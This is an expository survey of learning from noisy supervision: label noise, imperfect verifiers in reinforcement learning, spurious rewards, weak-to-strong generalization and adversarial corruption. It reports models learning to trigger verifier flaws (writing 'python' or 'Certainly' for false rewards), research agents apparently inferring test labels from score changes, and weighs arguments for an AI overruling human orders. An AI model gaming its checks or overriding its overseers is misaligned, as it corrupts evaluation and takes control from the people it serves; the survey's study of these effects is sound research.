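With enough data, no rule on a fixed list can match thousands of randomly flipped labels, but a large neural network can. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave standard image networks random labels and found that the networks could still fit their training data almost perfectly. That year, Devansh Arpit and colleagues reported that networks trained on a mixture of right and wrong labels usually learn the true pattern first and memorise the exceptions later.

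Suppose a network is trained on 1,000 similar photographs of cats, 200 of which are labelled "dog". The usual training loss for an example is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability that the network gives to the example's label, and each example pushes the network towards its label with a force of $1-P$. If the network starts at 0.5 for "cat", the right labels push towards "cat" with a total force of 400 and the wrong ones push towards "dog" with 100. The probability of "cat" rises until the two forces balance at 0.8, where 800 × 0.2 = 200 × 0.8. To lower its loss further, the network has to use details that distinguish one photograph from another, such as a shadow in a corner. If it has enough parameters and training continues, it will memorise the 200 wrong labels this way and do worse on new photographs that share those details.

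At the balance point, the loss is 0.22 on each right label and 1.61 on each wrong one. Several methods from before 2025 relied on this difference in loss. The simplest is to stop training early. Co-teaching (2018) trains two networks together, and each selects low-loss examples for the other to learn from. DivideMix (2020) sorts the examples into low-loss and high-loss groups, then treats the labels in the high-loss group as unknown.

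A high loss only means that a label doesn't fit the pattern the network has found so far. Suppose a collection of 10,000 photographs has 2,000 wrong labels and also includes 100 correctly labelled hairless cats, which the network still classifies as dogs with 80% confidence, giving each a loss of 1.61. A filter that drops everything with a loss above 1 might remove all 2,000 mislabelled photographs and every hairless cat. It will seem to work very well, since about 95% of the examples it removed had wrong labels. But the network will go on classifying hairless cats as dogs, and its loss on them will stay high because it no longer trains on them. Overall accuracy will hardly show the problem, since only 1% of the photographs are of hairless cats. Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that when many kinds of example are rare, a learner has to memorise some of them to predict well.

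The same filter keeps wrong labels that are consistent. If the workers had called every hairless cat a dog, the network would have learned the error quickly and its loss on those photographs would be low. A high loss is therefore a better reason to check a label than to discard it. Relabelling the 2,100 suspicious photographs would cost about a fifth as much as relabelling all of them, and would keep the photographs of hairless cats in the training set.

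These methods were designed for classification and don't carry over easily to language models that learn to reason. For example, *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that methods which estimate how often one label is replaced by another need a fixed set of labels, but a wrong answer to a maths problem could be almost anything.

### Correcting a reward with known error rates

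Many language models now learn mathematics and programming through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes an answer, and a program called a *verifier* compares it with an answer key or runs tests on it, then gives a reward of 1 or 0. Verifiers make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit of 226,000 answers that a rule-based verifier had rejected. The audit found that 38.5% of them were right and had usually been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

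If the error rates are known, there is a simple correction. Suppose the verifier rewards wrong answers with probability 0.1 and refuses right ones with probability 0.2. The average reward is then 0.1 for a wrong answer and 0.8 for a right one. Subtracting 0.1 turns these averages into 0 and 0.7, and dividing by 0.7 turns them into 0 and 1. So the learner should replace the observed reward $r$ with

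$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - 0.1}{0.7}$$

An accepted answer now earns 0.9/0.7, or about 1.286, and a rejected one earns −0.1/0.7, or about −0.143. The averages come out as they should:

$$\text{wrong answers: } 0.1 \times \tfrac{0.9}{0.7} + 0.9 \times \left(-\tfrac{0.1}{0.7}\right) = 0$$

$$\text{right answers: } 0.8 \times \tfrac{0.9}{0.7} + 0.2 \times \left(-\tfrac{0.1}{0.7}\right) = 1$$

If the verifier accepts wrong answers at rate $\rho_0$ and rejects right ones at rate $\rho_1$, the corrected reward is $(r-\rho_0)/(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)$, where $r$ is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. Individual rewards vary more as the denominator shrinks. With rates of 0.4 and 0.5, an accepted answer earns 6 and a rejected one −4. Wrong answers still average 0 and right ones 1, but estimating these averages takes many more answers.

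Researchers used this kind of correction for classification long before 2025. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, applied it to language models and found that a common training method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), cancels it. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If the verifier accepts two answers out of four, their advantages are +1 and the other two get −1. The corrected rewards give the same advantages, because the correction's subtraction and division also change the group's average and standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore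 use the correction instead of GRPO's advantage calculation.

They also propose a *forward correction*, which requires only the rate at which the verifier rejects right answers. If that rate is 0.2, each accepted answer gets a weight of 0.2 and each rejected one gets −0.8. The average weight for right answers is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers, their average weight is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. On average, training therefore works only by making wrong answers less likely.

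When Cai and colleagues added artificial errors to the rewards at rates of 0.1 and 0.2, small models trained with either correction performed nearly as well as those trained on clean rewards. They then used a real rule-based verifier and had a small language model re-examine a sample of its rejections to estimate how many were mistaken. The forward correction raised the four trained models' average scores on six maths tests by 1.4 to 2.4 points.

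These gains may not come from undoing errors. Each correction subtracts a constant from the raw reward and, in the first case, rescales the result. In the standard theory, subtracting the same constant from every reward doesn't change the average direction of learning, so if the errors are random, uncorrected training already moves in the right direction on average. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. One of Cai and colleagues' comparisons also suggests that more accurate rewards were not the main cause. When they let the small language model overturn rejections, with no further correction, three of the four models did worse than with the rule-based verifier alone, although the language model may also have accepted some wrong answers.

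The correction should matter more when a learner gets rewards from several judges with different error rates, because the same raw reward then means different things depending on the judge. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) trained agents to operate desktop software, with another model judging from the final screenshot whether the agent had finished its task. They set aside a third of their tasks, labelled with the true outcomes, to measure the judge's errors on each operating system. Agents trained on the corrected rewards succeeded 5.1 points more often than agents trained on the raw ones. But the best results came from training a separate agent for each operating system, and differences between systems can't explain why the correction helped those agents.

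### The point at which learning reverses

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when errors merely slow learning and when they turn it around. Let $J$ be the probability that the verifier accepts a right answer minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. This is also the difference between the average rewards for right and wrong answers. GRPO divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, so the average advantages differ by $J/\sigma$. If $p$ is the share of the model's answers to a question that are wrong and $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning, their simplified model gives

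$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\alpha\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive whenever the model gives some right answers and some wrong ones. If $J$ is above zero, wrong answers disappear. If it is zero, training has no direction, and if it is below zero, wrong answers take over. For random flips in both directions, $J = 1-2\eta$, so the threshold is again a flip rate of one half. Error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 give $J = 0.7$, and when half the answers are wrong, learning runs at about 70% of its normal speed. Flipping 40% of rewards gives $J = 0.2$ and a fifth of the normal speed. When Rad and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs, it went from improving to getting worse as $J$ fell below zero.

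The equation also shows that if the model never answers a question correctly, $p$ stays at 1 even when every label is correct, because there are no right answers to reward.

Real training departs from the equation in several ways. Developers stop after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning means lower final accuracy. They often also penalise the model for moving far from where it started, and Gupta and Joshi note that under this penalty the final accuracy depends on $J$ however long training lasts. The two kinds of error are also not equally harmful. In one set of runs at $J = 0.3$, models scored 20.8 without errors, 16.0 when most errors were rejected right answers, and 14.6 when most were accepted wrong ones. In another experiment, the model Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4.

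The measure is still useful for choosing a verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that, on one set of maths problems, a rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives $J = 0.90$. A language model acting as verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its $J$ was 0.50. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, all four models had lower average scores when a language model supplied the rewards than when the rules did.

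### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a model can improve even when the verifier tosses a coin, although $J$ is then zero and the model should learn nothing. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its score started at 49.4%. Rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 percentage points, rewards for matching wrong answers by 24.1, coin-toss rewards by 21.4, and rewards for any answer in the right format by 13.8. The same false rewards nearly always failed on models outside the Qwen family, such as Llama and OLMo.

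The proposed explanation starts from the model's habit of reasoning by writing Python code that it cannot run. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards, even with false rewards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. More frequent use of code can't explain the whole improvement, because if those two accuracies had stayed the same, going from 65% to 90% code would have raised the score by only about 8 points, and using code every time by 11.5. The model must also have improved within each kind of answer, or become better at giving answers in a form that the marking program accepted.

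It is also unclear why random rewards would strengthen a habit. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to *clipping*, a feature of GRPO that limits how much one update can change the probability of each piece of text. If the limit is 20%, a phrase with probability 0.8 can rise to 0.96, but one with probability 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. Random rewards push the probabilities of both phrases up and down, but clipping lets the more common phrase rise further, which can reinforce what the model already does often.

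Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated the size of this effect and concluded that it is too small to teach the model anything useful. They found that clipping makes a model's answers less varied, which does not in itself make them better. They also saw gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, so a habit peculiar to Qwen2.5-Math can't explain all the results.

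Another possibility is that the model had already seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. On new problems, only correct rewards led to steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that false rewards switch a model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, a competition set after the models' training data ended, are also consistent with this explanation. Rewards that didn't use correct answers changed the score on it by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

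None of these explanations is generally accepted, but in all of them the improvement comes from something the model had before training, because random rewards contain no information about which answers are right.

### Why the experiments on noisy rewards disagree

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the supposedly wrong answers that Shao and colleagues rewarded, with a stronger model and by hand, and found that about 16% were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the answer key listed only one, and in other cases the marking program had failed to recognise an equivalent expression. The model was therefore getting accurate feedback on these problems.

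After Zhu and Kang removed these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct answers, and no higher than when rewarded only for format. They also tried five improved training algorithms on data in which half of the answers were wrong, including Cai and colleagues' forward correction with the true error rate supplied. None was consistently better than ordinary GRPO on the same data, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on clean data.

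Two papers from April 2026 reported much more reassuring results. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) found only small losses at 30% noise, as did *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) in most of its settings. These papers use "noise" to mean different things.

| Study | Models and task | Errors | Result |
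|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, short Python programs | Random flips of every reward for a question, drawn afresh each time | About 2 points below clean at 30%, clear drop at 40% |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | The model's own wrong answers in place of the right ones | 1.5 points lost at 10%, 9.8 at 100% |
| Zhu and Kang | Five larger models, database queries | Human mistakes in 62% of the examples | 5.7 to 12.1 points lost |
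| Rahman and colleagues | Small Qwen and Llama models on maths, science and graph puzzles | The model's most frequent wrong answer in place of the right one | Most close to clean at 30%; Qwen on maths and science up to 70%; others worse from 50% |

Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a question came up. If the chance of a flip, $\eta$, is 30%, right answers to a question still earn more than wrong ones on most occasions, and the errors tend to cancel over repeated passes through the data. When a flip applies to a whole group of answers, it reverses every advantage, so the average advantage is $(1-2\eta)$ times the true one. Zhu and Kang's errors never cancel because the answer key contains the same wrong answer every time. The model was already inclined to give that answer, so it earned more than twice as much reward in training with these labels as with correct ones.

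Even with random flips, the harm depends on whether they affect whole groups of answers or individual ones. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, flipping 10% of whole groups lowered Qwen3 8B's best score from 0.900 to 0.891, but flipping 10% of individual answers lowered it to 0.864. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, flipping the whole group gives them the same reward, so their advantages are zero. Flipping only one gives that wrong answer an advantage of 2.65, and the model learns to repeat it.

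Zhu and Kang's results are harder to reconcile with those of Rahman and colleagues, who also used the model's own wrong answers as labels. Part of the difference depends on what counts as a small loss. On MATH-500, Zhu and Kang's best algorithm at 50% noise scored about 3 points below clean training, which is about a third of the roughly 9 points that the correct labels themselves added. The loss looks smaller next to the 29 points that Shao and colleagues gained with correct answers, but a model can gain much of that from format rewards alone.

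The choice of problems may explain more of it. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model had solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, so the model could solve every problem at least some of the time. Some of the labels they counted as wrong may also have been right. If the share of such labels was the same as in Shao and colleagues' data, a nominal noise rate of 70% would really be about 59%.

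Rahman and colleagues also found large differences between models, which resemble the older results on memorisation. On maths, the Llama model earned almost the same training rewards however many of the labels were wrong, so it was learning false answers about as easily as true ones. Trained on only eight problems, it came close to its maximum reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7. Llama's reasoning often did not support its answer, even when the answer was right. Rahman and colleagues then trained a small Llama model further on mathematical text, followed by solutions with the reasoning written out. After that, it could learn even when 70% of the labels were wrong.

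This makes it risky to apply one model's tolerance figure to another. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Most of the models were also small and far weaker than the best models of 2026.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In all these experiments, the errors did not depend on how the model worded its answers. Real verifiers often make mistakes that do depend on wording or format, and a model can learn to cause them. Egashira and colleagues studied this by adding a specific flaw to a verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which they could always calculate the true answer.

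Wrongly rejecting correct answers did limited damage when the model could avoid triggering the error. When the verifier rejected answers in a common mathematical format, the model stopped using that format and ended up about as accurate as with a perfect verifier. Wrongly accepting answers did more damage, because a verifier that accepted answers that were close but wrong was soon accepting almost everything. Nearly all answers then earned the same reward, so the model stopped improving.

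When the verifier accepted any answer that contained "Certainly", the model learned to open with it, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a perfect verifier. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write code that it couldn't run, followed by an invented result. A word that triggered a false acceptance only half the time didn't cause this harm, because using it didn't increase the reward enough.

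The verifier's error rate at the start of training did not predict any of this. At first the model rarely writes "python", so it rarely triggers the flaw and $J$ is close to 1. $J$ falls as the model learns to use the word, until right and wrong answers earn the same reward. Developers need to keep measuring the verifier's accuracy on the model's current answers, because a single measurement on a fixed set of answers will miss the problem.

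Egashira and colleagues also tried using a perfect verifier for some of the training steps. When they used it on one step in ten, training that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the model kept writing the trigger word.

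## When the learner knows more than its supervisor

The verifier that accepted any answer containing "python" was worse at checking sums than the model it was training. People could end up in the same position as AI systems improve. For example, a rater might approve a long program without noticing a security hole in it. The model that wrote the program might have found the hole if asked to look, but its training now rewards the flawed program. Researchers use the term *weak supervisor* for a person or model whose labels train a more capable learner, and they want to know when the learner will copy its supervisor's mistakes.

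### Small models as stand-ins for people

In 2023 nobody had a model far beyond human ability to experiment on, so researchers at OpenAI put a small model in the human's place. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, took three steps for each task:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on true labels, then had it label new examples. Its answers are the weak labels.
2. They fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the student, on the weak labels.
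3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on true labels. Its score is the ceiling.

The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) repeated the procedure with GPT-2, a model from 2019, as supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as student. On a set of science questions, the supervisor scored 64.7% and the student 77.9%, while the ceiling was 93.4%. The PGR is therefore 13.2/28.7, or 0.46.

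In the original experiment, students almost always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students could recover over 40% when the supervisor was not much smaller, but almost nothing when it was tiny. On the preference labels behind ChatGPT's reward models, they usually recovered only about 10%, which is a concern for RLHF because it relies on reward models.

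The students did copy some mistakes. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, and the student agrees with 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. In every hundred questions, the student corrects 12 of the supervisor's mistakes and adds 3.5 of its own, so it is right 78.5% of the time and agrees with the supervisor 84.5% of the time. Burns and colleagues often saw agreement well above the supervisor's accuracy, which can happen only if the student repeats some errors. Larger students repeated fewer errors.

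To reduce the copying, they trained the student partly on its own opinion. If $y_w$ is the weak label and $\hat{y}$ is the student's current answer rounded to 0 or 1, the new target is

$$(1-\alpha)\,y_w + \alpha\,\hat{y}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, if the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student favours "yes", the target is 0.65, so the student still favours "yes". For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But it strengthens the student's wrong answers as much as its right ones. When Lang and colleagues tried it on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the student's accuracy fell from 65.9% to 62.2%, below the supervisor's 64.9%.

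### Why a copy can beat the original

Burns and colleagues suggested that the student already has the knowledge it needs and mainly learns from the weak labels which task to do. If so, the effect should depend on pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this on hundreds of copies of the Pythia and OLMo language models, saved at different points in pretraining. Early copies failed to beat their supervisors, later ones succeeded, and the change was fairly sharp. Their theory also predicts that a student will improve at first and then level off at a point that depends on the supervisor's bias.

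*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses a simplified reward model. If pretraining has narrowed the relevant feature down to a space of $s$ dimensions, the number of weak labels the student needs grows roughly as $s^{3/2}$, however many dimensions the input has. The guaranteed upper bound on the student's error is no lower than about the supervisor's own error, so the analysis better explains why the student needs only a few labels than why it outperforms its supervisor.

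Students can also outperform their supervisors in mathematical models that have no pretraining, so existing knowledge can't be the full explanation. One reason is *early stopping*, which ends training before the student has fully copied the supervisor. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) found that stopping at the right time in simple networks can make the student's error proportional to the square of the supervisor's. Reducing the supervisor's error tenfold then reduces the student's a hundredfold.

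If this explanation is right, longer training should make the student less accurate, and in the 2023 experiment it did when the gap between the two models was large. The student's accuracy rose, then began to fall before the first pass through the data was complete. Stopping at peak accuracy would have raised the PGR on language tasks by about 15 percentage points, but finding the peak required true labels. Using the weak labels to decide when to stop raised the PGR by only about 5 points.

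*Regularisation*, which usually penalises complicated solutions, can also help a student outperform its teacher. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that a suitably penalised student can improve with scale faster than its teacher does. Limited data can have a similar effect. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) finds that early stopping lets the student outperform its teacher when data are abundant, but isn't strictly necessary when data are limited. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that even a student with the same capacity as its teacher, trained to the end with no penalty, can outperform it if given an intermediate number of weak labels. Too few labels carry too little signal, and too many let the student reproduce the teacher's noise. More weak labels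 therefore don't always help, although they do under some conditions when the student has more features than the teacher.

A more general account looks at the geometry of the supervisor's errors. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, split a supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent, $e_\parallel$, and a part that it can't, $e_\perp$. For a linear student that fits the labels as closely as it can, the squared errors are

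$$\text{supervisor: } \lVert e_\parallel\rVert^2 + \lVert e_\perp\rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \text{student: } \lVert e_\parallel\rVert^2 + A$$

where $A$ is the part of the truth that the student can't represent. The student wins when $\lVert e_\perp\rVert^2$ is larger than $A$. Suppose $A$ is 2 and the supervisor's squared error of 5 consists of parts worth 4 and 1. If the student can't represent the larger part, its own error is 3. If the larger part is the one it can represent, its error is 6, and it does worse than its supervisor.

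The explanations are largely compatible. Pretraining affects what a student can represent easily, while penalties and early stopping limit how much of the representable error it learns. The geometry also gives a reason for caution about human supervisors. GPT-2's mistakes may be hard for a larger model to represent, but a model that has learned to predict human writing can represent human misconceptions very well. It could therefore inherit them almost in full. Burns and colleagues similarly warned that their results might be too optimistic.

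### Keeping the labels that are probably right

A developer can also try to remove wrong labels before the student trains on them. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, did this with a small neural network that reads the weak teacher's internal activations, the numbers the teacher computes while producing an answer. They used questions with known answers to train the network to predict, from the activations at the end of each teacher answer, whether that answer was right. They then used the network to score the teacher's labels for new questions and trained the student only on the highest-scoring ones. The method relies on evidence that activations can indicate a wrong answer even when the text looks confident.

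For general knowledge, they trained the network on one multiple-choice test and used it on five others. The table gives students' average accuracy on those five.

| Labels used in training | Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | OLMo2, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Teacher's, unfiltered | 86.0% | 74.7% |
| Teacher's, trusted only | 87.1% | 80.9% |
| True | 87.0% | 81.2% |

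The Qwen student's teacher had 0.6 billion parameters and scored 52.6%. About 98% of the labels that the network kept were right, yet filtering added only 1.1 points over unfiltered labels, compared with 6.2 points for the OLMo student. Before any training, the Qwen student already outscored its teacher by enough to count as a PGR of 0.78. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measured progress from the untrained student's score. By that stricter measure, unfiltered labels recovered 87% of what true labels added, and trusted labels recovered 101%.

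On chess puzzles, the Qwen student scored 44.1% with trusted labels and 39.9% with true ones. When the researchers kept the same puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official answers, the student still scored 43.6%, so nearly all of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. The network favoured easier puzzles, but a random set of equally easy ones did not help this student. The largest OLMo student did much worse with trusted labels (41.5%) than with true ones (54.5%).

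The network needs a source of true labels, and what it learns is partly specific to the task's format. After training on one multiple-choice test, it worked on new ones, but it became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. The method would also need a different signal for labels from people, because a developer cannot read a human rater's activations.

A developer who has a small trusted check on the new task can use it to decide how many labels to keep. If $n$ checked labels score above a cut-off and a share $\hat{r}$ of them are wrong, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true share of wrong labels above that cut-off is at most

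$$\hat{r} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 400 checked labels and 95% confidence, the second term is about 0.06, so an observed error rate of up to 3.9% would satisfy a 10% limit. The formula applies to a cut-off chosen in advance, so trying many cut-offs on the same labels weakens the guarantee.

Lang and colleagues instead use questions with true labels to train the student to estimate the probability that it knows the answer. When the estimate is above 0.8, the student learns from its own answer. Otherwise, it learns from the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 as supervisor, this raised accuracy on the science questions from 77.9% to 83.3%. On the yes-or-no reading questions, accuracy reached 68.6%, far below the ceiling of 89.9%.

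Preference labels were the hardest case in 2023. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic spent seven days tuning four existing methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine AI agents, which reached 0.97 after 800 combined hours of work. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, applies Bayes' rule, using the strong model's own predictions as the prior and estimating how reliable each weak label is.

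The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and sometimes worked out test labels from changes in the score, so the 0.97 may be too high. Their best method also worked on separate maths and coding data. But when Wen and colleagues tried the Bayesian method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. They say the base model's own preferences, at least as they measured them, were too weak to correct the labels.

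### Choosing a supervisor

Li and Cai show that the most accurate of several weak supervisors can be the wrong one to choose, because a supervisor with large errors that the student filters out may be more useful than one with small errors that the student inherits. Without true labels, a developer may be unable to tell whether a supervisor helps at all. In one of their examples, two possible truths are consistent with the same labels and the same trained students. Under one, the student that learns from the first supervisor has a larger squared error than the supervisor (4.25 compared with 3.25), while under the other its error is smaller (8.25 compared with 11.25).

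A small number of true labels can be enough to choose between the candidate students. The number needed depends on the unresolved differences between the candidates, which involve at most $m-1$ unknown quantities for $m$ supervisors, and not on the size of the student's representation. These results are for linear learners, so they only suggest what to expect from a fine-tuned language model.

The mix of examples also affects whether the student outperforms its supervisor. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied data with a misleading cue, such as photographs in which cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. Cows on sand are then a minority group. In their theory, if the minority's share is the same in the supervisor's training data as in the data it labels, the student always does better than the supervisor given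 enough labels. If the shares differ, the student may do worse however many labels it gets, and its advantage tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about helped when the shares were far apart, and nobody had to mark the minority examples.

### Whether a learner should overrule people

A learner that can reject some labels during training could also reject orders. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, give a mathematical argument that sometimes it should. In their model, a robot tries to help a person who knows what they want but makes mistakes when giving orders. The person orders action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\beta}$, where $Q(a)$ is how good the action really is for them and a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. The robot uses all the orders so far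 to infer what the person wants, then takes the action that seems best.

A robot that always obeys does exactly as well as its orders. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot which draws the best inferences about what the person wants does at least as well on average, and that it will obey every order only if the person never makes a mistake. Suppose a supervisor in the plant wants leaks stopped but names the wrong valve one time in ten. An obedient agent closes the wrong valve just as often, while one that has worked out the purpose of the orders can usually close the right valve instead.

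The proof assumes that the robot's model includes everything the person cares about. Suppose a coffee robot can use a fast, a medium or a slow grinder, and its owner orders the medium one because it is the quietest. If the robot's model includes speed but not noise, the fast grinder is best for someone who likes speed and the slow one for someone who dislikes it. The medium one is never best, so the robot will treat the order as a mistake every time. In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often and still did better than if they had followed every order.

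The paper also describes how the robot can check whether its own model is wrong. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have followed that order if it had seen no others. If it uses the paper's simpler method of inference, the answer should nearly always be yes. If the answer is often no, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. The agent with the jammed sensor had no such test, and treated every disagreement as evidence against the technician. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until then. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, also think that a machine that always obeys may be unsafe, but add that machines make mistakes too, so operators should sometimes reject a machine's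 non-compliance.

The case for overruling people depends first on whether the learner knows better. For factual labels, a trusted check can test this. If a student is right on 85% of yes-or-no questions and its supervisor on 70%, then in every hundred questions the student is right in 15 more of their disagreements than the supervisor is. But suppose ten of those hundred questions are about the plant's pipework, and the supervisor gets nine of them right and the student five. Overruling the supervisor on those ten would lose four correct answers. The student's overall record doesn't justify overruling the supervisor on every subject, just as a trust network's record on multiple-choice questions doesn't justify relying on it for chess.

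The case also assumes that there is a fact the robot can know better than the person. An order to close valve 4 may be mistaken about which valve is leaking, and the robot may have better evidence about that. But if someone says they want their coffee bitter, the robot has little evidence to the contrary beyond what they said or chose before. The 2017 model assumes that a person's wants are fixed and that any order that departs from them is an error. A robot that relies on this model can't tell a change of mind from a mistake, so it may "correct" someone back to a preference they no longer have.

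A defender of overruling could reply that people do misjudge their own wants. Someone may order a third coffee late at night and regret it every time, and a robot with a record of those regrets could predict the next one better than they can. That is a factual prediction, which the robot can check the next morning. But predicting the regret more accurately doesn't settle whether it should count for more than what the person wanted the night before.

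The experiments on preference labels don't answer this question either. Their ceiling is a model trained on people's own judgments, so a PGR of 1 would mean that a student trained on a weaker model's labels had recovered what people said they preferred. It could not show that the student knew better than those people what they wanted.

An agent can also question an order it doubts instead of disobeying it. The robot in the 2017 model can only follow an order or do something else, but an agent in a plant can reply that valve 5 seems to be the one leaking and ask which valve the supervisor meant. Asking causes a short delay but lets the supervisor mention something missing from the agent's model. Acting without asking is easier to defend when the leak is urgent and the agent has a tested record of finding leaks.

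## Deliberate falsehoods: what a learner cannot detect unaided

The weak supervisors in these experiments did not make their mistakes on purpose. A source that wants to deceive can work out what honest people would say if the facts were different, and say that. If it succeeds, the learner receives the same data whether the claim is true or false, so it cannot find out which by analyzing the data.

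### Two worlds, one set of data

Suppose six technicians report on two valves that the agent can't see. Three say that valve 4 is open and valve 5 is shut. The other three say the reverse in just as much detail, and each group accuses the other of lying. The agent would hear the same six reports whichever group was honest, so it can't tell from the reports alone which group to believe.

The agent's answer can depend only on what it hears, so it sides with the first camp with some probability $q$ that is the same in both worlds. It is wrong with probability $1-q$ in the first world and $q$ in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one of the worlds it is wrong at least half the time. Hearing from sixty technicians split thirty to thirty would not help, and neither would a cleverer method. The reports have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the agent keeps its prior belief.

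A weaker version of the argument applies when the two worlds produce similar data rather than identical data. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the two worlds' probabilities for any set of possible reports. The two error probabilities then add up to at least $1-d$. This is Le Cam's two-point method. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) applies it to human feedback that is systematically biased in some share of the situations a model meets. The two worlds differ only in what people really want in those situations. If something flags these situations for the learner, the learner can concentrate its questions there, and the number of questions it needs is inversely proportional to their share.

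### How much corruption a learner can survive

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li used the same argument to bound how much adversarial corruption a learner can tolerate. In their model, each training example is genuine with probability $1-\eta$. With probability $\eta$, an attacker supplies any example it likes. The attacker knows the right answers and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power.

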